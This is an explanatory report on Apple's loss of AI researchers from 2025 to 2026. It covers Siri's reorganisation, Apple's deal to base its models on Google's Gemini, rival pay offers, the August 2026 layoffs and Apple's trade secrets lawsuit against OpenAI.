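The reorganisation also left Mike Rockwell, who had gained most from it, dissatisfied. In April 2026, MacRumors' *Vision Pro Creator Mike Rockwell Has Considered Leaving Apple* relayed a Bloomberg report that he had thought about leaving or becoming an adviser as soon as 2027. He had reservations about reporting to Federighi and wanted a bigger job. Years earlier he had been on course for a post close to chief technology officer, but that plan depended on headsets replacing the iPhone, and the Vision Pro sold poorly. 9to5Mac's *Apple executive in charge of Siri revamp has considered stepping back* quoted Bloomberg's view that he was unlikely to leave before the Siri upgrade was complete.

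He had reportedly made the same complaint in early 2025, when he lost the argument over whether to report to Cook. The consistency gives the account of that meeting some support, although both stories come from the same reporter.

Ternus succeeded Cook as chief executive on 1 September 2026, but Rockwell's future remained uncertain. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Boss May Leave* (2026), the November report that Rockwell might give up Siri also said he could leave Apple altogether in 2027, and Gurman called the possible move a major blow. In the same week, *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* (Levytam, 2026) relayed a report that Ternus had pressed Federighi in a private meeting for a more ambitious AI plan. Rockwell had long thought that Federighi, his boss, lacked urgency about AI, so Ternus may have been closer to Rockwell's view than to Federighi's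 on this point.

Sebastien Marineau, a deputy of Federighi's, might share Rockwell's duties with Subramanya. Some people at Apple see Marineau as a possible successor to Federighi, according to Rechsteiner. Giving Subramanya part of Siri would partly undo Apple's March 2025 split by bringing the assistant and the models closer together below Federighi.

These reports describe what Rockwell was considering, and executives often consider leaving and then stay. Rechsteiner points to Johny Srouji, Apple's chip chief. In December 2025 Gurman reported that Srouji was seriously thinking of leaving. Srouji promptly contradicted this in a memo to staff and later became chief hardware officer. Gurman had also reported that Cook was trying to keep Srouji by offering him a large pay package and more responsibility, so the original report may have been right about Srouji's thinking at the time.

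Rockwell's case shows that the new reporting lines caused friction among top executives. It is weaker evidence about researchers several levels below, who were not competing to report directly to the chief executive.

### The case for the reorganisation

AppleInsider instead interprets the changes of 2025 as giving each team a clearer job, and the exits as ordinary turnover that happened at the same time. Apple moved robotics to the hardware division and Siri to the Vision Pro group, which left Giannandrea's organisation to concentrate on foundation models. Because this division of work survived his departure, AppleInsider infers that Apple had planned it regardless of who was in charge.

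Bloomberg's reporting supports part of this. Gurman also reported in April 2025 that the moves would give Giannandrea's group more time to work on the underlying models. The old arrangement had obvious faults. The Information described long-running tension between the software and AI groups, which had different working cultures, and people inside Apple complained of a lax attitude that slowed engineering. By December, Apple had put both Siri and the models under Federighi, which at least gave one executive the power to settle disputes between the two groups.

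The December leadership change fits the description "planned" better than the March one does. Apple looked for a second AI leader for much of 2025, and it had been easing Giannandrea out for months before it announced his retirement in December. In March, however, Apple moved Siri to Rockwell within weeks of the postponement, after an emergency meeting and a quarrel over who would report to whom. AppleInsider itself acknowledges that the changes may have been meant to punish failure as well as to meet new deadlines.

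More clearly defined work would also have helped keep the model builders only if they trusted Apple to use what they built. For nine months after March 2025 they had the narrower job that AppleInsider describes, but executives in another division were deciding what would run inside Siri and were looking at outside suppliers.

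## Apple's decision to build on Google's models

Apple chose Google's models after more than six months of tests and negotiations, during which it also considered using its own. This gave the AFM team good reasons to be unhappy, and Bloomberg reported that many people left because of it. That is plausible for some departures after the spring of 2025, but it can't explain the earlier ones, and nobody has confirmed it for any of the five people who left in January.

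### The talks with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In April 2025, Apple still planned to run the new Siri on its own models, according to an article that Fortune carried that month.

By the end of June, Apple was also considering an alternative to that plan. It had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to train versions of their models that could run on Apple's cloud servers for testing, according to *Apple eyes AI boost with Anthropic or OpenAI*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in the South China Morning Post. Using its own servers would let Apple keep control of users' data even with another company's model. Apple also kept developing an in-house version called "LLM Siri".

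According to Bloomberg, quoted in iDownloadBlog's *OpenAI or Anthropic could rescue Siri, proving Apple’s incompetence in AI*, Mike Rockwell and Craig Federighi started the review after they took over Siri. Apple's testers compared Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and The Decoder reported that Claude performed best. 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp* (2025) reports that executives thought Claude suited Siri better than anything Apple had built. Apple has not published the tests, so outsiders don't know how far behind its own models were.

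Adrian Perica, Apple's head of corporate development, then opened talks with Anthropic. The two companies disagreed over Anthropic's demand for a multibillion-dollar annual fee that would rise sharply each year. Android Authority reported that this demand led Apple to consider other suppliers.

On 22 August, Bloomberg's *Apple Explores Using Google Gemini AI to Power Revamped Siri* (2025) reported that Apple had recently approached Google, which had begun training a model for Apple's servers. Apple was building and comparing two versions of Siri. One, called Linwood, ran on Apple's models, and the other, Glenwood, ran on outside technology, according to the Bloomberg passage that 9to5Mac (2025) quotes.

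A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that in the autumn the company had made "a conscious decision to not become the custom model provider for Apple", preferring to work on its own device. 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI decided against Siri deal* points out that this doesn't establish that Apple ever offered OpenAI a contract. A company that had lost the bid might also say the same thing. An Apple spokesperson told The Information that Siri would keep its option of passing some questions to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple* (2026).

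### The agreement and its reported terms

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google published a two-paragraph joint statement announcing a "multi-year collaboration" under which the next generation of Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The models would help power future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personalised Siri due that year. Apple Intelligence would keep running on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute.

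The companies did not disclose a price, and the next day Fortune (2026) listed the price and length of the deal among the open questions. The best-known figures come from unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025), published on 5 November while the companies were still finalising the agreement. According to those sources, Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a custom model with 1.2 trillion parameters. The model Apple runs on the iPhone has about one four-hundredth as many.

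In January, a person familiar with the agreement told the Financial Times that it was a cloud computing contract that could bring Google several billion dollars over time. That total fits $1 billion a year but doesn't confirm it, since other combinations of price and duration would fit too. For comparison, *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts Google's payments to Apple for being the iPhone's default search engine at $20 billion a year.

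Anthropic would have cost Apple $1.5 billion a year, according to another Bloomberg figure, repeated in a CNET article that appears in APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*. This seems inconsistent with the "multibillion-dollar" fee reported in June, unless Anthropic lowered its price or the figure covers only the first year. Either way, Apple could have afforded it. Its operating cash flow in the last quarter of 2025 was $53.9 billion, according to the earnings call transcribed in Snell's *This is Tim* (2026). That is about $590 million a day, more than the reported difference between Anthropic's and Google's annual prices.

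Tim Cook explained the decision differently. On the 29 January call, the analyst Ben Reitzes asked how Apple chose Google. Cook replied that Google's technology would provide "the most capable foundation" for Apple's models, almost the same wording as in the joint statement, and declined to discuss the terms. But Apple's testers had reportedly preferred Claude in the first half of 2025. Google's models may have overtaken Claude by the time Apple decided, or Apple may have meant the most capable model on terms it would accept. There are no public test results from the autumn that would show which explanation is right.

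The agreement also gave Apple more freedom than the first reports suggested. In *Apple Can 'Distill' Google's Big Gemini Model*, Lessin, Efrati and Woo of The Information, citing a person with direct knowledge, report that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres. Apple can adjust how the model responds (fine-tuning) and use it to produce smaller models (distillation). In distillation, engineers give the large model many requests, collect its answers and train a small model to imitate them. The small model can do a narrow range of tasks nearly as well, at a fraction of the cost, and may fit on a phone.

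### What remained for Apple's model builders

The AFM team still had a product after the agreement. Bloomberg reported in January that Apple still relied on its own models for on-device features. Gurman had listed some of these in July 2025, including summarising emails and web articles, creating custom emoji and sorting notifications by priority. When the analyst Krish Sankar asked how Apple's models would now relate to outside ones, Cook answered that Apple would "independently continue to do some of our own stuff". He didn't specify what that would include, but described the technology behind the personalised Siri as a collaboration.

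Siri was the most important product, though, and the one on which the team had wanted to prove itself. Apple internally called the custom Gemini model Apple Foundation Models Version 10, according to the DeepLearning.AI summary, which relies largely on Bloomberg's reporting. A model largely built by another company would therefore succeed the team's own models under the same name.

How much a researcher lost from the decision probably depended on which stage of training they worked on. Pretraining is the most expensive stage, and a company that starts from Gemini doesn't need to repeat it. Fine-tuning and distillation still require post-training expertise, and making models run fast on Apple's chips remains useful whoever trained them. By this reasoning, Bailin Wang, whose website described a pretraining job, had more to lose than Zirui Wang, who had led post-training. But both left, so the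 stage of training can't fully explain the departures.

The division of work may also affect how much computing power Apple's researchers get. Apple had needed thousands of specialised chips to pretrain its own server model, and researchers can't test ideas about large models without machines on that scale. Once Google supplies the large model, executives have less reason to reserve chips for a second one. This is an inference, since nobody has reported that Apple cut the team's share. On the January call, finance chief Kevan Parekh mentioned recent spending on Private Cloud Compute, which runs finished models for users, but warned analysts against drawing conclusions from Apple's capital spending.

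A job at Apple also affects a researcher's career prospects, because employers judge model builders largely by the models they have shipped and the papers they have published. After Ruoming Pang left, the recruiter Aaron Sines told the Financial Times that the exit signalled "a crisis of confidence" and that clients now considered it "open season" on Apple, as 9to5Mac reported. As a recruiter, Sines may be exaggerating. But if other laboratories come to think of Apple's models as second-rate, a researcher does better to leave early, and each exit gives those who remain more reason to go. However, experience adapting a very large model to run on hundreds of millions of phones is rare, and some employers would pay well for it.

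Apple reportedly regarded the arrangement as a stopgap. *Apple nears deal to pay Google $1B annually to power new Siri* (Malik, 2025) relayed Bloomberg's report that Apple would use Google's model until its own were powerful enough. In January 2026, Bloomberg still thought Apple was unlikely to depend on partners indefinitely, because the stakes were high and it needed to offer something distinctive. That would give an ambitious researcher a reason to stay and build the replacement. But the contract was for several years, and Apple would need experienced model builders to replace Google's model, so each departure made the arrangement more likely to last. The new models Apple presented in June 2026 were still developed with Google, using the technologies behind Gemini, according to *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026).

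### The dispute over open-source models

Before the talks with outside suppliers became public, the AFM team was already disagreeing with Federighi over whether to release its models as open-source software. According to The Information, a release in early 2025 would have let the team show its progress and get help from outside researchers.

Releasing the models would also have let anyone who downloaded them measure how much worse the iPhone versions were than those for computers and data centres. A phone has much less memory and power than a server, so engineers have to shrink a model to fit, which makes it less accurate. The Information described the drop in accuracy as dramatic but gave no figures.

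Federighi rejected an open-source release in an email to Pang, according to two people with knowledge of the matter. He argued that other companies had already released enough open-source models to encourage research. He accepted that a release would show that Apple's software performed worse than some models from Alibaba and Google. But the greater worry, the people said, was that the public would think Apple was making too many compromises to run AI on iPhones.

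The first argument makes sense for the field, since one more open model would probably have made little difference to outside research. It doesn't hold for the researchers who built Apple's models, because a release by Alibaba doesn't show what those researchers can do. The second argument is about Apple's reputation. Running AI on the device was central to how Apple marketed Apple Intelligence, and a public comparison between the phone and server versions would have shown how much performance Apple gave up by doing so.

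9to5Mac's *Apple almost open-sourced its AI models, here’s why it didn’t* treated the email as near-confirmation that the on-device approach was holding Apple's models back. That goes a little too far, because in the reported version Federighi was worried about what the public would believe and did not necessarily believe it himself. The email is not public, and its exact wording could change this reading.

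Apple did open the on-device model in a more limited way. In June 2025 it announced the Foundation Models framework. Holmes and Tilley's *Developers Eye Apple’s Models for ‘Invisible’ AI Features* describes how the framework lets app developers use the model for free and run it on people's devices. Developers can send the model requests and judge its answers, so the phone version was open to scrutiny, but the framework doesn't provide the larger versions for comparison. Apple also continued to publish technical reports about its models and maintained MLX, an open-source framework for running AI on its chips. Researchers at Apple could therefore publish their methods more easily than their models.

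Federighi's refusal to release the team's models looked worse after the talks with Google began. He had refused partly because a release would invite comparison with companies such as Google, and within months he was considering Google's technology for Siri. Researchers on the team could neither show their models outside Apple nor count on the company to use them in its most prominent AI product. But the dispute over the release would have existed without the Google agreement, so anyone who left over that dispute was not leaving because of outsourcing.

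### Whether outsourcing caused the exits

Bloomberg attributed "many" of the exits to outsourcing, in a statement that The Star reprinted. Why people resigned is harder to establish than where they went.

The best support comes from what staff told reporters in the summer of 2025. Gurman reported that the talks had hurt morale and that several engineers were planning to leave. According to 9to5Mac's account of the June report, some team members felt Apple was making them scapegoats for its slow progress in AI. The Information found that researchers had heard only praise for their work until Apple announced the Siri delay, and that the news about outside models also surprised them. Tom's Guide's *'Earthquake inside Apple'* describes uncertainty inside the company about whether it wanted to compete directly with other model builders.

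Most of this evidence comes from Bloomberg and The Information, whose stories several other websites repeated, so it is narrower than the number of articles suggests. Still, the two publications found similar discontent. Bloomberg reported it at the end of June 2025, a week before the news of Pang's departure. The Information wrote later, to explain departures that had already happened, so its sources may have been more inclined to recall grievances.

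The timing of the January exits also fits, though only loosely. Apple and Google announced their agreement on 12 January, and Bloomberg reported on 30 January that the five had left in recent weeks. People usually need weeks to interview and negotiate, so some of the five had probably decided before the announcement, but they could have known about the deal because Bloomberg had reported in November that it was nearly final. A larger problem is that Apple also moved the AFM team under Federighi in December. It is impossible to tell from the dates whether a researcher who resigned in January was reacting to the new supplier, the new boss or both.

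Other evidence counts against Bloomberg's explanation. MacRumors' *Apple's Real AI Crisis Isn't Siri, But the Talent It's Losing* (2025) dates the start of the exodus to around January 2025. Rockwell and Federighi began the review of outside models only after Rockwell took over Siri in March, so the review can't have caused the first exits.

The pace of departures did not change much either. The Financial Times counted around a dozen between January and early August 2025, or about 1.7 a month. Bloomberg reported "well over a dozen" in the next six months, or at least 2.2 a month. The increase is smaller than one would expect if outsourcing had become the main reason to leave. The comparison is rough, partly because the earlier period includes June and July, when the team already knew about the talks. Several of the best-known exits, including Pang's, came in those two months or soon after,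 so the rate before the talks may have been lower than 1.7. That would make Bloomberg's explanation more credible.

Zirui Wang's career shows how hard it is to attribute a departure to one cause. According to Wang's profile on The Org, a site that collects organisation charts, Wang worked at Google from 2020 to 2023, joined Apple, then left for Elon Musk's company xAI in September 2024 and stayed until March 2025. By July 2025, Gurman had named Wang as a possible manager at Apple, so Wang must have returned. If the profile is right, Wang had already left Apple once before the company considered replacing its models in Siri, and the move to DeepMind was a return to a former employer. However, the profile lists the Apple and xAI jobs in a confusing order, and Wang has not publicly confirmed it.

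Pay is the obvious alternative explanation. Meta offered Pang tens of millions of dollars a year, far more than Apple paid, and others also left for companies that were bidding heavily for researchers. But pay and the decision to use Google's models can both contribute to a departure. An engineer building the model for the next Siri may ignore recruiters until learning that Google will build it instead. That engineer could truthfully give either reason for leaving.

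Neither Bloomberg nor anyone else has reported any of the five giving a reason for leaving. The evidence is enough to conclude that outsourcing made the AFM team less attractive to work for, and outsourcing probably contributed to some exits after June 2025. It may have contributed to "many" exits, but Bloomberg has not published enough evidence to show that. The explanation is weaker still for Stuart Bowers, who worked on Siri, because Siri stood to gain from a better model.

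### From Apple to its supplier

Zirui Wang and Bowers went to the laboratory that was building Apple's models, which put Apple in an odd position. Apple pays Google for technology, and Google hired two people who knew where Apple's own efforts had fallen short. Wang knew how Apple trained its models to follow instructions, and Bowers knew how Siri matched requests to actions.

Apple needs staff who can tell whether the model Google delivers is good enough, adapt it to Siri and eventually replace it. If those people go to work for Google, Apple has less expertise to question Google's work or bargain over the next contract. But if Wang or Bowers worked on the joint project, Apple might benefit from having someone at Google who understands its software.

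It is not known whether either of them works on Apple's project at DeepMind. Bloomberg reported that they were joining DeepMind and that DeepMind was helping Apple build its core models, but it did not say that either would work on those models. Even if Bowers works on Gemini, as 9to5Mac wrote, the job may not involve Apple, because Google also uses Gemini in its own products and sells it to other customers. Apple and Google have not disclosed whether their agreement restricts what former Apple employees may work on.

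People had been moving between the two companies long before the agreement, mostly from Google to Apple. Pang came from Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021. Amar Subramanya had also worked at Google. AppleInsider names three more former Google researchers, Li Xiao, Christopher Fifty and Jun Xu, on Zhifeng Chen's team. Given this history, the fact that two people left Apple for Google does not necessarily mean that Google was using the contract to recruit from its customer.

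DeepMind soon had similar troubles. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the laboratory was struggling to keep top researchers and that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines in recent months. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the company for failing to prioritise AI coding. Staff were also fighting with management over defence contracts.

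## Pay offers from rivals, and how Apple kept and replaced staff

Rivals offered some of Apple's AI researchers far more than Apple was willing to pay, and Apple made counteroffers to only some of them. High pay didn't always keep people at their new company, as Ruoming Pang left Meta after about seven months even though it had promised him more than $200 million. Meta's and Google's offers to the people who left Apple in January 2026 are not public, so the evidence on pay comes mostly from the departures of the previous summer.

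### Meta's offer to Ruoming Pang

When news of Pang's departure broke on 7 July 2025, Gurman reported that Meta had offered a package worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Two days later, Bloomberg put the total at more than $200 million over several years. A total of $200 million comes to $50 million a year over four years or $40 million over five, which is consistent with the first report and doesn't imply that Meta raised its offer.

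A package of this kind has several parts, and they differ in what the employee keeps after leaving early.

| Part | How it works | If the employee leaves early |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | The company pays it every month | It stops |
| Signing payment | The company pays it at or near the start | The employee keeps it, unless the contract requires repayment |
| Shares released over time | The employee receives them in instalments, a process called vesting | The employee usually loses the shares that have not vested |
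| Shares with performance conditions | They vest only if the company meets a target, such as a certain rise in its share price | The employee usually loses them |

Most of Pang's package was in shares, and most of the pay depended on performance targets and years of service, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million to Join Its Superintelligence Effort*. AppleInsider, relaying the same Bloomberg story, said that one such target might be a rise in Meta's share price and that the shares would vest over more than the usual four years. It also said that the large signing payments make up for the equity a new hire gives up by leaving a start-up. The $200 million was thus the value of the package if Pang stayed for years and Meta's shares did well.

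An employee who leaves early can lose most of a large pay offer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company promises $200 million over five years: $1 million a year in salary, a $15 million signing payment and $180 million in shares that vest evenly each month. An employee who leaves after seven months would receive about $600,000 in salary, the signing payment and $21 million in shares, but forfeit the other $159 million in shares. If the shares also had performance conditions, the employee might not receive even the $21 million.

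Some offers were structured differently. Fortune (2025) reported packages at Meta of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year for some people and shares that often vested immediately. Shares that vest immediately give employees no incentive to stay. Meta may have offered different terms to different people, and Bloomberg's account is more specific about Pang's.

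The largest sums probably went to very few people. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reported that Meta had hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from companies including Anthropic, Apple, Google and OpenAI. Ten came from OpenAI, and Meta had offered none of them $300 million. So in the summer of 2025, Meta's new laboratory was hiring more people from OpenAI than from Apple.

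### Pang's move to OpenAI

At Meta, Pang oversaw the computing systems on which the superintelligence group trains and runs its AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team* relayed a report from The Information that he had left for OpenAI after about seven months, which puts the move at around February 2026. OpenAI had recruited him aggressively for several months, so it must have started when he was still fairly new at Meta. The Information cited an OpenAI spokesperson for the hire, which is better evidence than there is for most reported moves between these companies.

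Pang's move from Meta to OpenAI doesn't show that money is unimportant to such people. OpenAI's offer is not public, and it may have made up for whatever Pang gave up at Meta, since companies usually compensate new hires for the unvested shares they leave behind. OpenAI was also still a private company, and shares in a fast-growing company that may later go public can attract someone even if they are worth less at the time.

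The move shows that a very large package with delayed payments can fail to keep someone for even a year. Pang had stayed at Apple for about four years on much lower pay. If Apple had matched Meta's offer, it might have kept him only until another company made him an offer, and it would still have been asking him to build models that its executives were thinking of replacing.

It also fits Meta, which had the lowest retention of the four AI companies in SignalFire's figures. Haoxuan You and Bailin Wang joined Meta within weeks of Pang leaving, so if either went there partly to work with their former boss, they had little time to do so.

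Among the January departures, pay is a plausible motive for You and Bailin Wang, who went to Meta, a company known for high offers. It is a poor explanation for Yinfei Yang, who left to start a company, since founders usually take a modest salary and hold shares that may turn out to be worthless. There is no evidence on whether pay influenced Zirui Wang and Stuart Bowers, who went to Google DeepMind.

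### Apple's pay and counteroffers

Apple did not try to match Meta's offer to Pang, reportedly in part because the package exceeded what Apple's other executives received. AppleInsider included Tim Cook among them, which looks wrong. Apple's proxy statement to shareholders valued Cook's 2024 pay at about $74.6 million and that of its other top executives at about $27 million each. At $40 million to $50 million a year, Pang would have earned more than the executives above him but less than Cook.

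Apple's median employee earned about $115,000, according to the same proxy statement, but that figure covers the whole company, including retail staff, and is a poor guide to what an AI researcher earns. Gurman reported only that Meta was offering top engineers many millions of dollars a year, "significantly more" than Apple paid for similar work.

Apple could have afforded to pay more, but a company can rarely keep one exceptional deal secret, and colleagues then ask for the same. Paying each of the roughly 100 people on Pang's team $10 million a year would have cost $1 billion, about the reported annual price of the finished model Google supplied. Nobody has reported that Apple's executives made this calculation, but it suggests why outbidding Meta for a whole team might have looked like a bad bargain.

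Another group, the engineers behind Apple's open-source MLX software for running AI on its own chips, threatened to leave in June 2025. AppleInsider, citing Bloomberg, reported that Apple nearly lost the whole team and made counteroffers to keep it. The account gives no amounts, and it's unclear whether Apple offered cash, shares or something other than pay.

Apple might fight harder to keep the MLX team than to keep Pang because the software helps sell Macs to people who work with AI, and Google could not easily supply a substitute. Losing a whole team at once is also more damaging than losing people one by one, because nobody remains who knows how the software works. These are guesses about Apple's motives, but they fit its willingness to buy in a large model while keeping the software for its own chips.

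In late July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple was also slightly raising pay on the AFM team, including for people who had not threatened to leave, though it still paid far less than its rivals. Such raises probably work best on someone who is undecided and has no outside offer yet. They can't do much against an offer several times as large. At least seven members of the team still left between September 2025 and January 2026, though more might have gone without the raises.

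AppleInsider also argued that paying people to stay does not keep them motivated. Tom Gunter left that June after eight years, and some of his colleagues thought his expertise would be hard to replace. Money could have delayed a departure like his, but it would not have settled whether Apple would use the team's models in Siri.

### Replacing the people who left

Apple first filled the gaps with existing staff. Zhifeng Chen took over from Pang, and people close to the team told Gurman that Chong Wang, Zirui Wang, Chung-Cheng Chiu and Guoli Yin might become managers under Chen. Of the four, only Zirui Wang was reported to have left by the end of January 2026, six months into the new structure.

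Apple may have added the new layer of managers to limit the damage from later exits. When Pang left, most of the engineers lost their boss, and nobody just below him was used to running part of the group. With several managers, the loss of one affects fewer people.

Google was the other main source of replacements. Amar Subramanya, Apple's new head of AI, and more than half of Chen's team had worked there. Hiring from Google made it easier to find people with experience of large models, and perhaps also to work with Gemini. But much of the team therefore had contacts at the company now building Apple's most important model, and Google could use those contacts to hire them back.

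Apple does not publish the size of the AFM team, so it's impossible to say whether hiring in 2026 made up for the losses. Even a full headcount would not show whether Apple had replaced the departing researchers' knowledge. A person who has led post-training knows which kinds of example answers made a model worse and which scoring systems the model learned to exploit. Laboratories seldom publish their failures, so a new hire has to learn many of them from colleagues or by repeating the experiments.

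### The layoffs of August 2026

In August 2026 Apple laid off about 100 people in its Siri and software groups and about 100 more in the Vision Products Group, which makes the Vision Pro headset, according to MacRumors' *Apple Guts Vision Pro Gaming and Immersive Video Teams, Trims Siri Staff* (2026). Apple largely shut down the headset's gaming team and shrank the group that makes its immersive video. Early reports that week put the headset cuts at about 60 people, before Bloomberg published the larger figures.

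Apple told Bloomberg that it was realigning some teams and would "create new roles as part of this change" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Apple lays off staffers ahead of CEO change*). The cuts affected about 0.1% of its workforce, based on the 166,000 full-time employees it last reported. Oreskovic thought Apple had timed the layoffs so that John Ternus, who was to become chief executive just over a week later, would not have to begin with them.

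TNW's *Apple cuts more than 200 jobs across Siri and Vision Pro* reported that Apple cut Siri jobs because it was rebuilding the assistant on a new architecture that required different expertise. Engineers had to extend the old Siri by hand for each new kind of request, whereas a Siri built on a language model learns many of its decisions from examples. Some engineers can do both kinds of work, but a company making this change needs fewer people to extend the assistant by hand and more to work on the language model.

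The researchers who left in January had skills that rivals wanted and Apple still needed, whereas the people Apple laid off in August had worked at least partly on technology it was retiring. Counting the two groups together would therefore give a misleading total for Apple's loss of AI talent. The layoffs show that Siri's organisation was still changing 17 months after Mike Rockwell took over, and they may have given even those who kept their jobs a reason to look elsewhere.

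More news of Siri layoffs came on 22 November. MacRumors' *Gurman* (2026) relayed a report that Apple's "recent" cuts had affected people working on the assistant's older infrastructure but not those working on its newer AI systems. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Reportedly Cuts Siri Jobs Tied to Older Infrastructure*, described the cuts the same way.

It's unclear whether the November stories describe another round of layoffs. The word "recent" suggests new cuts in the autumn, since the August layoffs were three months old by then. But the description closely matches the reason given for those layoffs, and Gurman may only have been adding detail about who had lost their jobs in August. Until someone reports a separate date or number, the November stories shouldn't be counted as another hundred job cuts. They do support the view that Apple was protecting the people who worked on the new system.

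### Why Apple can't stop people from joining rivals

Apple and most of the companies that hire from it are based in California, where employers can do very little to stop someone from joining a competitor. State law voids almost all non-compete clauses, which in many other places can bar employees from working for rivals for months or years after they leave. The main exception is for people who sell a business and agree not to compete with its buyer.

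California's rule is meant to let people practise their trade freely and to help new companies by letting experienced workers join them. Silicon Valley grew up partly because of it. Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) quoted Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, who said that hiring hundreds of people from Apple is not illegal in California, but that it would be a problem for OpenAI if those people had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

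Trade secret law covers that second case. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Someone who changes jobs may use general skill and experience but not the former employer's secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can order a person or company to stop using a secret. It can't forbid someone to take a job, and it can attach conditions to the job only if there is evidence of a threat to misuse secrets, not merely that the person knows them.

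An AI researcher who has spent years on pretraining at Apple can generally take a pretraining job at Meta and use the judgement gained from that work, but can't bring along Apple's training code, its data or a confidential file listing the settings of its best model. Cases between these two are harder to settle. For example, a researcher may remember that a certain mixture of data worked badly, and it is difficult to prove whether a later decision at another company came from that memory, from a published paper or from common sense.

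Apple could therefore respond to the departures in two ways, by making staff want to stay or by suing over particular secrets once it had evidence that someone had taken them.

### Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026. In its complaint, Apple (2026) described the case as being about "former employees stealing Apple's trade secrets for the benefit of OpenAI". The defendants are Chang Liu, a former iPhone hardware engineer; Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who is now OpenAI's hardware chief; two OpenAI entities; and io Products. According to PPC Land, Tan co-founded io in 2024 with other former Apple executives, and OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would buy the company for about $6.5 billion.

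Apple alleges that OpenAI encouraged job candidates who still worked at Apple to study confidential material before their interviews and to bring components and prototypes to "show-and-tell" sessions, according to Fortune (2026). Apple also accuses the individual defendants of using its information to learn more from candidates during interviews, and of teaching new hires how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple. It is suing for theft of trade secrets under federal law and is also suing Liu and Tan for breach of the intellectual property agreements they signed with Apple.

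Apple states in its complaint that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI (Miller, 2026, *Apple lawsuit reveals how many of its former employees now work at OpenAI*). It uses the number to explain why people at OpenAI know confidential information about Apple, which it argues OpenAI then exploited. It doesn't allege that all 400 took something. In August, Apple added that it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level" (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*).

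OpenAI denies all of it. It first said it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets. Its longer reply, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), argued that Apple employees had asked Liu for help finding files after he left in January, and published messages to support this. In several of them, former colleagues do ask him technical questions about their work. In March, one person whom Liu had apparently added to such a conversation called it "highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

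The messages support OpenAI's account of how Liu came to discuss Apple's work after leaving, but they don't settle whether he used Apple's files for OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), Apple's forensic expert concluded that Liu used a file containing a trade secret in March 2026. The defendants' expert offered a narrower denial, finding no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform.

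OpenAI also complained that Apple never raised its specific allegations before suing. It published emails in which Apple's outside lawyer mixed up OpenAI's general counsel with a former Apple employee and thanked the wrong man for a phone call. But the same emails show that the lawyer had written to the general counsel in February about former Apple employees keeping confidential information. So OpenAI knew of the general complaint five months before the suit, even if it didn't know the details.

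OpenAI also argues that Apple's real complaint is that employees left, and that the suit is meant to discourage people from joining a competitor. In October, Judge Edward Davila found OpenAI's objection that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous", and refused Apple's early request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. But he ordered the defendants to hand over the guides and scripts they had used to interview Apple candidates for OpenAI's hardware group, and allowed Apple to question Liu and Tan under oath.

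The next day, 14 October, Davila said at a hearing that he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring the use of Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less willing to let Apple inspect every device that might hold its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that OpenAI had only "a few bad apples" among the 400, though in August Apple had described company-wide wrongdoing at OpenAI.

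That same day, OpenAI voluntarily agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues, Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* that the company also agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. For now, this gives Apple much of what it wanted from an injunction. OpenAI gives up little if, as it maintains, it has no such secrets, and the agreement is not an admission that it does.

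According to Claims Journal, OpenAI alleges in turn that a worker who moved from Apple to OpenAI and later returned to Apple transferred over 100 secret documents about an upcoming product to private accounts. Apple replied that it had found no evidence of this.

At the end of October, Davila ordered OpenAI to provide more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). He also set a schedule that starts the trial no earlier than July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026). The two sides were still exchanging filings on 30 November. Davila did not decide in the October orders or in his remarks at the hearing whether anyone stole anything.

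The case is almost entirely about hardware. Both individual defendants worked on hardware, and the secrets at issue concern product design, manufacturing, components, testing and Apple's supply chain. OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a doughnut-shaped smart speaker. Of the AI staff the press has named as leaving Apple since 2025, five are known to have joined OpenAI, including Pang, who went to Meta first. They make up about 1% of the 400, and none is a defendant.

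Neither Bowers nor any of the four AI researchers in Bloomberg's January report went to OpenAI. Apple filed the suit more than five months after that report, but it could still affect researchers who are thinking of leaving now. They remain free to join a rival, but they have seen Apple examine former employees' messages and devices in court, and a careful person would check more thoroughly what is still on their laptop on the last day.

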